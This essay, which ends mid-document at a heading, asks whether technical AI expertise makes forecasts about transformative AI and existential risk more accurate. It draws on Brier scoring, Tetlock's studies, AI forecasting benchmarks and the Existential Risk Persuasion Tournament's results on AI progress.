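# Does technical expertise improve forecasts about transformative AI and existential risk?

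## What counts as technical expertise, and how forecasts are judged

People with quite different kinds of knowledge publish forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They include machine-learning researchers, who study programs that learn from data, as well as economists, philosophers, journalists and online essayists. They also include superforecasters, who are generalists with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Some forecasts concern how soon AI will reshape the economy. Others give a probability that AI will kill everyone or permanently cripple civilisation.

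Estimates of existential risk from AI differ widely, even among people with strong technical credentials. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the estimates of two computer scientists. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero.

A reader who finds a machine-learning researcher at 20%, a superforecaster at 1% and an essayist at 60% has to decide whose forecast to trust most. The researcher knows how the systems work, which seems a good reason to trust hers, but technical training covers only part of what her forecast depends on. It also depends on what firms and governments will do with the systems, on arguments about machines that nobody has built yet, and on her ability to turn all of this into a sensible probability.

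### What the forecasts are about

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that sets off a change in society at least as large as the one that came with farming or with the industrial revolution. He then offered a more detailed version, which any one of these would satisfy:

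- AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology, where that technology goes on to drive a transition of this size.
- AI that could do the jobs that made up most full-time employment in 2016, or more than half of world wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of hiring people.
- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself drives such a transition.

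Karnofsky called even this version "far from precise" and noted that neither definition strictly implies the other. Because the wage test concerns what AI could do and the comparison with the industrial revolution concerns what happens to the world, two forecasters could agree that AI had passed the wage test and still disagree about whether the transition had happened.

Readers also tend to picture too small a change. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because they had heard of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much milder change. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the shift that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than those around the Black Death and the two world wars. The comparison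 conveys the scale of the change but does not provide a test for whether an advance in AI qualifies. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what it would mean for such an advance to bring about change "comparable to the industrial revolution".

A standard definition of "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who applied the term in *Existential Risks* to an outcome that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Extinction is therefore only one form of existential catastrophe, and not every extinction qualifies. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so what matters is premature extinction. A person's probability of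 existential catastrophe by 2100 should be at least as high as their probability of human extinction by 2100, since it covers more outcomes. Some apparent disagreements between forecasters arise partly because some were asked about extinction and others about existential catastrophe.

### Five things "expert" can mean

"Technical expert" most often means a machine learning researcher. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey by the project AI Impacts, invited people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. These researchers know how training works and which ideas have already failed, but most know this for only one part of the field. Field quotes Yampolskiy's remark that AI researchers are typically experts in a sub-branch such as computer vision, and that this does not make them experts in the others. Karnofsky had a related worry that, if a few approaches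 turn out to be general enough to produce transformative AI, the people working on them know something their colleagues do not, yet a poll average counts everyone equally.

Engineers at frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, have a different kind of knowledge. They see results before publication and know what the next training run is meant to achieve. They also have a career stake, and often a financial one, in how these questions are answered. A survey sample drawn from conferences includes some of these engineers but doesn't separate out their views. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public about whether AI could have experiences, noted this limit in its own sample and suggested studying the developers of frontier systems separately.

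Another kind of expertise is knowledge of a field that AI might affect. A biologist, for example, knows which steps in making a pathogen are hard to learn from text, and an economist knows how long firms took to reorganise around earlier technologies. Neither needs to know how to train a model, and a forecast about pandemics or economic growth may depend more on their knowledge than on an AI engineer's.

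Familiarity with the literature on AI risk is a separate kind of knowledge. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people and got 111 responses, mostly from academic researchers. He asked how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm. Only 2% had never heard of logistic regression, a basic statistical method, or had heard only the name. The figure was 63% for "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. The safety researchers in the sample knew the safety terms better and the machine-learning terms slightly less well, but there were only about ten of them, so this comparison is weak evidence. Knowing an argument's name doesn't mean that the argument is sound or that the person is a good forecaster. People who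 already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it.

Forecasting skill is the ability to give probabilities that prove accurate when checked against what happens. Superforecasters have a documented record of this. Most earned the label by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency, according to Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. That record comes mainly from geopolitical questions, so whether the skill carries over to AI still has to be tested. Most AI researchers have no such record, good or bad. *Thousands of AI Authors* acknowledges that its respondents have, as far as its authors know, no unusual skill at forecasting in general. It still ranks them among the people best placed to make educated guesses, because they know the technology and how it tends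 to progress.

A person can know more about technical work in AI than about the future of the field. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a poll from the early 2010s that reappeared online in 2025, asked respondents to rate their own expertise from 0 to 9. They averaged 6.26 for technical work in AI and 5.85 for the poll's questions about the future of the field. The gap is small and self-ratings are weak evidence, but respondents evidently distinguished between the two.

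Studies mix the five meanings in different proportions, so a result for one group of "experts" does not transfer to another. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 recruited specialists in nuclear war, pandemics and climate as well as AI. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey that began in 2025, policy professionals were the largest of the four expert groups at recruitment. If superforecasters match the experts in studies like these, they would not necessarily match frontier engineers on a question about training methods. Likewise, if frontier engineers did better at predicting next year's test scores, that would show that their knowledge helps predict test scores, but it would not show whether it helps predict extinction.

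Groups' forecasts also differ for reasons other than knowledge. Karnofsky suspected that people who answer questions about AI timelines may be unusually enthusiastic about the technology, and so lean towards early dates. He also thought most survey answers were off the cuff. A panel of superforecasters who spend an hour and a half on a survey differs from a sample of busy researchers in effort as well as training.

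### How to score a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, after a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. For a question with a yes-or-no outcome, take the probability the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. Then average over all the questions:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 25% chance and another gives it 10%. If the event happens, the first scores (0.25 − 1)² = 0.56 and the second scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81, so the first does better. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.06 and 0.01, and the second does better. One question is therefore weak evidence of who is the better forecaster. Over a long series of similar questions, a forecaster who always says 25% will score better than one who always says 10% if the events happen more than 17.5% of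 the time, and worse if they happen less often.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that weather forecasters could not game. Squaring achieves this. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is q but announces p, her expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). She cannot change the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q. Someone who believes 70% and announces 70% expects a score of 0.21. If she announces 100% to look decisive, she expects 0.30. (Brier's original formula added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2 and gave figures twice as large as the modern ones used here.)

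A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which she gives 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration is valuable, but a forecaster can be well calibrated and know almost nothing. In Brier's example of ten forecasts, it rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.21. The actual forecasts got a better score, a little under 0.10, because they moved towards 0% or 100% on the right occasions. Brier noted that forecasts near the extremes are generally the most useful, provided the forecaster has the skill to justify them.

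The constant 30% is an example of a baseline, a simple rule that anyone could apply without expertise. Two other baselines that matter for technology are predicting no change and predicting that the current trend will continue. A forecaster who cannot beat these rules has added nothing to them, however good her score looks. In the XPT, individual forecasters failed to beat either rule on the questions with known outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. The institute, which ran the tournament, attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.

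Combining forecasts is another way to do better than most individual forecasters. On any one question, the median forecast is at least as close to the truth as half of the individual forecasts, because those on the opposite side of the median from the truth are no closer to it. Someone who beats the median on one question often does worse than it on the next, so few people beat it over many questions. Murphy and colleagues note that researchers have devised more elaborate methods, but that a simple median performs quite well across contexts. The method relies on people making different mistakes. If a whole profession underestimates the speed of progress, its median will too. Because aggregation itself can improve accuracy, comparing the median of fifty generalists with one engineer's forecast tests aggregation as much as expertise.

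### Changing a forecast when evidence arrives

Scores judge a forecast after the event. Bayes' rule says how a forecast should move beforehand, when new evidence comes in. Its simplest form uses odds, so that a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are your odds before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are your odds after. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a neighbour is at home, and then you see a light in her window. When she is at home, a light shows on 80% of evenings. When she is out, a timer turns one on 20% of evenings. The likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying by 4 gives odds of 4 to 4, which is a probability of 50%. Someone who started at 50% and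 saw the same light should end at 80%.

Two people can thus agree on how strong a piece of evidence is and still make very different forecasts. Technical knowledge seems most likely to help with the likelihood ratio. If a new model does well on a hard mathematics test, a researcher may know whether the answers had leaked into its training data, and so whether the result means much. Technical knowledge helps less with the prior for human extinction, which has no past cases to count.

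### What can be scored now

A forecast can be scored after its date has passed if someone decided in advance what would count as a yes. This works for forecasts of results on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) or a company's revenue in a given year. Even these questions need careful wording. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI use in school hours from their analysis because respondents had badly misread it.

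Forecasts about transformative AI are harder to score because its definition leaves so much to judgment. Question writers sometimes get around this by asking what a particular person or group will say. One XPT question asks whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. LEAP asks its members to predict which of three descriptions of AI progress the average member will choose in 2030. Both questions will resolve, but they measure how well forecasters predict opinions about AI rather than AI progress itself.

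Forecasts of extinction by 2100 cannot be usefully scored. If humanity survives, a forecaster who said 10% will receive a Brier score of 0.01 and one who said 1% will receive 0.0001. That difference would be weak evidence about which forecaster was better, because it comes from a single question and both thought survival was more likely. If humanity does not survive, nobody will be left to score the forecasts.

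Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions that resolve soon are of debatable relevance to the catastrophe, while those that are clearly relevant may take decades to resolve. They suggest using clusters of early-warning questions, each with its own link to the long-run outcome. They also propose reciprocal scoring, in which organisers randomly split highly accurate forecasters into teams and each team predicts the other's median forecast. This gives feedback within days, even for a question about 2100. They hope that the best way to predict a thoughtful team's forecast is to work out the right answer, and they cite earlier work in which reciprocal scores closely tracked ordinary accuracy, at least over short periods. But two teams with the same blind spot would predict each other very well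 even if both were wrong, and Karger and colleagues advise treating such measures warily, as imperfect proxies.

A direct test of whether technical expertise improves forecasts of extinction would need people who differ in technical knowledge but are alike in forecasting skill, effort and prior worry about AI. It would also need many scored questions about catastrophes of the relevant kind. Researchers could in principle recruit the people, and they can already score many forecasts about near-term AI progress, but no such catastrophes have occurred to score forecasts against. Anyone who trusts a forecaster's extinction estimate because they predicted benchmark results well is therefore assuming that the same knowledge helps with both kinds of forecast.

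## Experts and generalists in other fields

Researchers cannot score forecasts of extinction, but they have compared specialists with non-specialists on many questions that have since resolved. The best-known comparison is in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Beginning in the 1980s, he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on political and economic trends. He typically asked them how likely it was that a measure such as a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next few years.

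The experts answered questions inside and outside their fields. According to the summary in Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields. They also struggled to beat a rule that projected past frequencies forward, at least for changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators.

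Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, repeats the harsher, popular version of this result, that the specialists were no more accurate than a chimpanzee throwing darts. Tetlock and colleagues reject that reading and complain that critics of expertise often exaggerated how badly the experts did.

Tetlock called the non-specialists "dilettantes", a word he defined only in the book's last appendix. Gavin Leech, co-author of *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Leech and Yagudin, 2022), went back to the book and found that they were people with doctorates answering questions outside their precise area. A group of undergraduates did far worse than the experts. The book is therefore good evidence that specialists in Soviet politics forecast it little better than scholars of other regions did, but poor evidence that people with no relevant training would have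 done as well. In AI, the nearest equivalent would be comparing an engineer who trains language models with an academic in another field who follows the news about them.

### Forecasts over 25 years

Most of those forecasts covered one to five years, a shorter period than many forecasts about transformative AI cover. Tetlock also asked a few people to forecast up to 25 years ahead, and the last of those questions resolved in 2022. In 1988 and 1997 he asked which countries would openly declare themselves nuclear powers and prove it with a test explosion. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change through war, negotiation or secession. He left out countries like Iceland, where the answer was too easy.

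Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. People counted as specialists if they reported having worked extensively on the topic. There were four proliferation specialists in the first round, and eleven proliferation specialists and nine border specialists in the second. The rest were well-educated generalists. The table gives average Brier scores over the 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts.

| Topic | Questions where a change occurred within 25 years | Specialists | Generalists |
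|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 5 of 42 | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders and secession | 9 of 40 | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The specialists clearly did better on proliferation. They also beat a demanding baseline that gave every country the frequency of change that actually occurred, which nobody could have known in advance. Both groups beat that baseline on borders, but the small difference between them was not statistically significant.

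Specialists and generalists both overestimated nuclear proliferation, but the specialists did so less. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. Tetlock and colleagues had expected professional interest to distort the specialists' forecasts, since people who study proliferation gain importance if it looks likely. This is only one profession, but it suggests that people who study a danger professionally don't always exaggerate it more than others do.

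The specialists' advantage also grew as the forecast horizon lengthened. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up by the same team, measured how well forecasters ranked countries by risk. The score is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen country that went nuclear than to one that did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the 25-year questions, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89.

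This is probably the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes technical knowledge helps with long-range forecasts, but it is fragile. The five positive outcomes came from three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea), two of which counted twice because Tetlock asked about them in both years. Respondents spent about a minute on each country and had to round every answer to the nearest 10%, so 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues say they chose slow-moving topics to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success.

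The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. This question is much closer to existential risk, because the event would be catastrophic and had not happened since 1945. Proliferation specialists put the chance at 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, while the generalists said 13% and 18%. No one did so, and the specialists therefore had the better Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06.

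Tetlock and colleagues then calculated how the scores would have changed if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007. The specialists would have scored 0.85 and the generalists 0.73, reversing the ranking. As with extinction, which group looks wiser depends on a single event. Over longer horizons the two groups hardly differed. Specialists gave a 40% chance of nuclear use within a century and generalists 42%, so choosing the specialists' forecast because of their record would barely have changed a reader's estimate.

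### The claim about intelligence analysts

Most of the enthusiasm for generalist forecasters comes from the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. The project entered thousands of volunteers in the tournament where most superforecasters earned that label. The volunteers forecast events over periods of months. The project trained some of them in probability and put some into teams.

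AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that superforecasters typically stayed in the top 2% afterwards, so their success was not just luck. The best forecasters were more intelligent and open-minded than other participants and revised their forecasts more often. They also knew more about politics, so "generalist" here does not mean someone who knows little about the subject.

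The most famous claim about superforecasters is that they beat professional intelligence analysts by 30%, even though the analysts could read secret material. The claim became public in a November 2013 *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius. Later writers usually supported it by citing an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein and colleagues, which covered 139 questions.

Leech and Yagudin examined the comparison made by Goldstein and colleagues. The analysts' forecasts came from an internal prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as the forecast. The project's forecasts came from its most accurate method of combining survey answers, which gave more weight to people with good records and relevant expertise, then pushed the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%. This method scored 0.15 on a version of the Brier score, about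 35% better than the analysts' market, which scored 0.23.

But the project also ran its own prediction market, which did about as well as the analysts' market. The plain average of the project's forecasters did notably worse than the analysts. Much of the famous gap may therefore come from how the project combined its forecasts. Goldstein's team also chose the winning method after seeing the results, although several of the project's other methods came within 2% of it.

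Commenters on the review found further problems. One pointed out that the winning method drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers as well as a few dozen superforecasters. The company that now employs superforecasters later confirmed that the paper had no superforecaster-only group. A market restricted to superforecasters did about as well as the winning method the following year, which gives the popular version some indirect support. The same commenter noticed that Ignatius's column appeared months before the 2015 paper's data ended, so he must have relied on something else. Another, Christian Ruhl, said that somebody had leaked early results to Ignatius.

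Ruhl's more important objection was that nobody knows whether the analysts were forecasting in their own fields. An expert on the Horn of Africa, for example, might have been trading on the price of the rouble. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (Mandel, 2019) describes the analysts as a small, self-selected group who may have been better at forecasting than their colleagues. So we can't tell from the 30% figure whether generalists forecast better than domain experts.

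Leech and Yagudin searched for every study comparing forecasters with experts and found surprisingly few. In the best of these, skilled forecasters and health professionals performed about equally, and an unpublished extension of that work gave the forecasters an advantage of roughly 3%. Leech and Yagudin suspected that expertise might help more in machine learning, because predicting which abilities a larger model will have requires some understanding of how models improve. But they saw only a 40% chance that it would be better to look beyond generalists to machine-learning professionals who enjoy forecasting.

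### Health and the economy

Specialists do better when compared with people who have no relevant background. In April 2020 Gabriel Recchia, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts, such as epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 members of the public to predict four outcomes of the COVID-19 pandemic by the end of that year. The experts were more accurate than even the most numerate quarter of the public, but they still badly underestimated the pandemic. For each prediction, they gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the right answer. About three of each expert's four ranges should therefore have contained it, but on average only 1.8 did.

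In economic forecasting, a group's consensus can be accurate even when its members' individual forecasts are not. Meyer, Mihaylov and colleagues (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, compared forecasts of US economic growth from company finance chiefs and professional forecasters. The finance chiefs disagreed with each other about three times as much as the professionals did and made larger individual errors. But the two groups' consensus forecasts were about equally accurate, because many of the finance chiefs' errors cancelled out.

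In the same paper, doubling the number of finance chiefs cut the error of their consensus by about 11%. The reduction would have been about 29% if their mistakes had been independent, but they made some of the same mistakes. For the same reason, a survey of thousands of AI researchers may be hardly more accurate than a survey of hundreds.

### When expertise makes forecasts accurate

The psychologist James Shanteau argued in 1992 that whether experts predict well depends mostly on the task. He listed weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges among the experts who perform well, and clinical psychologists, parole officers and stockbrokers among those who perform poorly. The first group tends to work on stable, repetitive problems and soon finds out whether its judgments were right. The second group mostly has to predict human behaviour, often without learning the outcome.

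Daniel Kahneman, who was sceptical of expert intuition, and Gary Klein, who admired it, reached a similar position in a joint paper in 2009. They proposed two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict outcomes, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. When neither condition holds, an expert may still feel confident, so confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

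The proliferation study only partly fits this theory, because the specialists did well even though nobody gets quick feedback on 25-year forecasts. A plausible reason is that a weapons programme needs reactors or centrifuges, takes years and leaves traces, so someone who understands those steps can tell which countries are further along. Border changes depend more on wars and political crises, which specialists are less able to predict. Feedback may therefore matter less where experts understand a slow process that determines the outcome.

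An engineer at an AI company is well placed to learn to make some forecasts. She repeatedly predicts how training runs will go and finds out within weeks whether she was right. Forecasting next year's benchmark results is similar. She gets much less practice at predicting how quickly hospitals will adopt a system or how a government will respond to an accident. She gets no feedback on forecasts of AI takeover, so how much her expertise helps there depends on whether a takeover would be more like a weapons programme, with steps a specialist can follow, or a border war.

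### Forecasting technology

Some technology forecasts are old enough for researchers to check. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that old forecasts are often imprecise, and that even precise ones can be hard to check if nobody kept measuring the quantity in question. One forecast clear enough to check, from 1980, projected that world population would rise from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was a little over 6.1 billion.

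In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel judge the list in 2002, and fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright attributed the success in computing to steady long-run trends in cost and performance. His study compared fields of technology and didn't include forecasts by non-experts, so it doesn't show whether technical training improved accuracy.

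Forecasts of AI itself have a weaker record. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) judge in *Forecasting AI Progress* that most earlier attempts were not very effective. Their main exception is a forecast in a 1995 textbook by the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Russell and Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a machine would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

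Extending the trend in chess ratings took no special skill, but knowing that ratings were a good measure and that the trend would continue took expertise. Most other forecasts concerned machine intelligence in general, which has no agreed scale, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that this may be why those forecasts failed. Transformative AI has no agreed scale either. A researcher can extrapolate benchmark scores, but she still has to decide what score would mean that the economy is about to change.

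### Crowds, field by field

A crowd's accuracy also varies by subject. In October 2026 Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University and colleagues published an analysis of 1,014,122 forecasts in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The forecasts covered twelve fields over ten years and came from three prediction markets (Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold) and the forecasting site Metaculus. According to the abstract, which Tabarrok (2026) quotes in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, the forecasts were highly calibrated overall but had systematic errors in some important areas.

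Crowds gave too much probability to events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and too little to events involving elections, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026). Gilead also told the Israeli newspaper Globes, in *החוקר שבדק מיליון הימורים ומוכן להמר בעצמו על תוצאות הבחירות*, that 80% of the questions concerned sport and economics, and that forecasts were less accurate for events further ahead. The good calibration across a million forecasts is therefore mostly good calibration about sport and economics. Applying that record to AI means extending it from fields with plenty of feedback to technology, where the same crowds tended to overestimate the probability of events. The study did not separate specialists from other participants, so it does not show whether engineers make the same error.

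### AI systems as forecasters

The newest generalist forecasters are AI systems. Most use large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text, to read the news and produce a probability with reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute compares them with people on ForecastBench, an ongoing benchmark where higher scores are better. In October 2026 Harford reported scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI system and 62.8 for ordinary people. According to the Hindustan Times, an analysis by the institute in July had already suggested that AI was on par with superforecasters. On September 5th an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth. The contest lasts four months and has hundreds of entrants.

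Some experts on these tests dispute that AI has caught up with human forecasters. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) gives superforecasters a Brier score of about 0.039 on questions drawn from prediction markets, against 0.059 for the best AI. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, and its figures date from the spring. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that, as of May, professional forecasters still beat individual bots in another series, FutureEval.

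A more basic problem is that the AI systems in ForecastBench can see the market's price when they answer a market question. *The copier line* compared 527 entries with those prices. After correction for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen and none did significantly better. A system can therefore get a respectable score by staying close to the human crowd's forecast, but on AI takeover it would have no crowd with a tested record to copy.

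AI developers can give a system only the information available before some past event, ask for a forecast, correct its mistakes, wipe its memory and start again. No human expert can practice this way or get as much of the quick feedback that Shanteau, Kahneman and Klein thought essential. The method works only where there are past outcomes to learn from, so it should help more with forecasts of interest rates than with forecasts about the first machines able to replace most workers.

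It is unclear how much further AI forecasters can improve. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters, and a 30% chance that it will level off near them because world events are too chaotic for anyone to predict much better. Matching human forecasters over a few months does not show that AI can match them over decades. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks people still do better on questions that take years to resolve, but good AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this properly. An AI forecast made today about the state of AI in 2031 can't be scored for another five years.

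## Tournaments that set experts against superforecasters on AI

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) allows a more direct comparison of AI experts and skilled generalists than studies from other fields, which can't settle which group forecasts AI better. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters to forecast threats to humanity and many shorter-term trends. Some of the shorter-term questions have since resolved.

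### How the tournament worked

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained the format to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants began by forecasting alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams and asked for another revision. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again. Participants explained their reasoning throughout and wrote more than five million words.

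Everyone had to answer the main questions about catastrophe and extinction. Each person also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions and could answer more if they wished. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives a total of 59 questions, whereas the institute counts 172, probably because it treats each date or part of a question as separate.

The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring, which here meant scoring participants on how well they predicted the answers of other experts and superforecasters. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, the organisers also rewarded good written explanations. Superforecasters got better reciprocal scores, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups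 were about equally good at predicting the experts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small community who have discussed forecasts with each other a lot, so familiarity with each other may explain their better scores.

### Who counted as an expert

Published accounts differ on the size of the two groups. Hadshar gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while Williams, who wrote up the results on biological risk, gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams must be right, because Hadshar's table includes AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters.

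The institute recruited its experts through advertisements, university departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk. It also posted an invitation on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people already worry about such risks. When a reader asked about this, Williams replied that the biological-risk experts were probably more worried about catastrophe than people at a typical health security conference. The AI experts may have been unusually worried too, if the institute recruited them the same way.

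Each field had only a few experts. The biological risk group had 14, including eight graduate students and only one professor. Half the group had dropped out by the final survey. Karger remembers about ten nuclear experts. About 30 AI experts answered the compulsory questions on AI risk, and probably fewer answered each question about AI benchmarks, because those were optional.

It is also unclear how many of these 30 had technical expertise. Karger describes the experts as people who publish reports in their field, or who work in industry and have a strong record on frontier topics. Both an engineer who trains models and a think-tank researcher who writes about AI policy would qualify. The XPT therefore compares superforecasters with people who study AI, only some of whom know how to build it.

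### Scores on the resolved questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. They covered biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the scores in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Both groups underestimated AI, but superforecasters underestimated it by much more. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened.

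| AI outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic and professional subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

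The experts gave each of these outcomes at least twice the probability that superforecasters did, but still thought each less likely than not. Both groups therefore underestimated AI progress, the experts by less. On the Olympiad gold, the experts' higher forecast earned only a slightly better Brier score, where lower is better. Their 8.6% scores 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3% scores 0.95, while an uninformed guess of 50% would have scored 0.25.

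The Olympiad result also involved some luck. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that the systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems, which was just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything a system had managed. If the exam had included one more very hard problem, the systems might well have missed gold, and the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast would have looked sensible.

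Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference was not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, that is roughly the gap between an average participant and one at the 57th percentile.

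The institute also tested educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. This suggests that some mixture of knowledge, skill and effort matters a great deal, although the public sample had not spent months discussing the questions in teams.

Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, over five times the gap between experts and superforecasters. Like the individual participants, the median did not beat trend extrapolation, and there was only weak evidence that it beat predicting no change. For the tournament's short-term questions as a whole, asking several people would have helped more than choosing between experts and superforecasters.

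### How experts could lead on AI and draw overall

The four AI outcomes in the table make up about a tenth of the resolved questions. Many of the others were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and everyone who gave such an event a low probability got almost the same Brier score. Averaging over many such questions can hide a large advantage on a few AI questions.

The experts also lost ground on climate technology. The table shows each group's median forecast for 2024.

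| Quantity in 2024 | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

Both groups were far too optimistic about direct air capture. Experts expected it to remove 60 times as much carbon dioxide as it did, and superforecasters expected 32 times as much.

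Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. The two groups of experts were mostly different people, since "domain expert" meant an AI specialist on the AI questions and a climate specialist on the climate questions. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect a lot from it, and the AI experts happened to work on the one that advanced quickly. If so, their greater accuracy on AI would be little evidence that technical knowledge improves forecasts.

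The overall tie is also weak evidence. With only 38 questions, many of which barely distinguish between forecasters, the institute could easily have missed a real difference between the groups. I would put little weight on the tie when deciding whom to trust about AI. The AI questions are more relevant, but there are fewer of them.

### Steinhardt's benchmark contests

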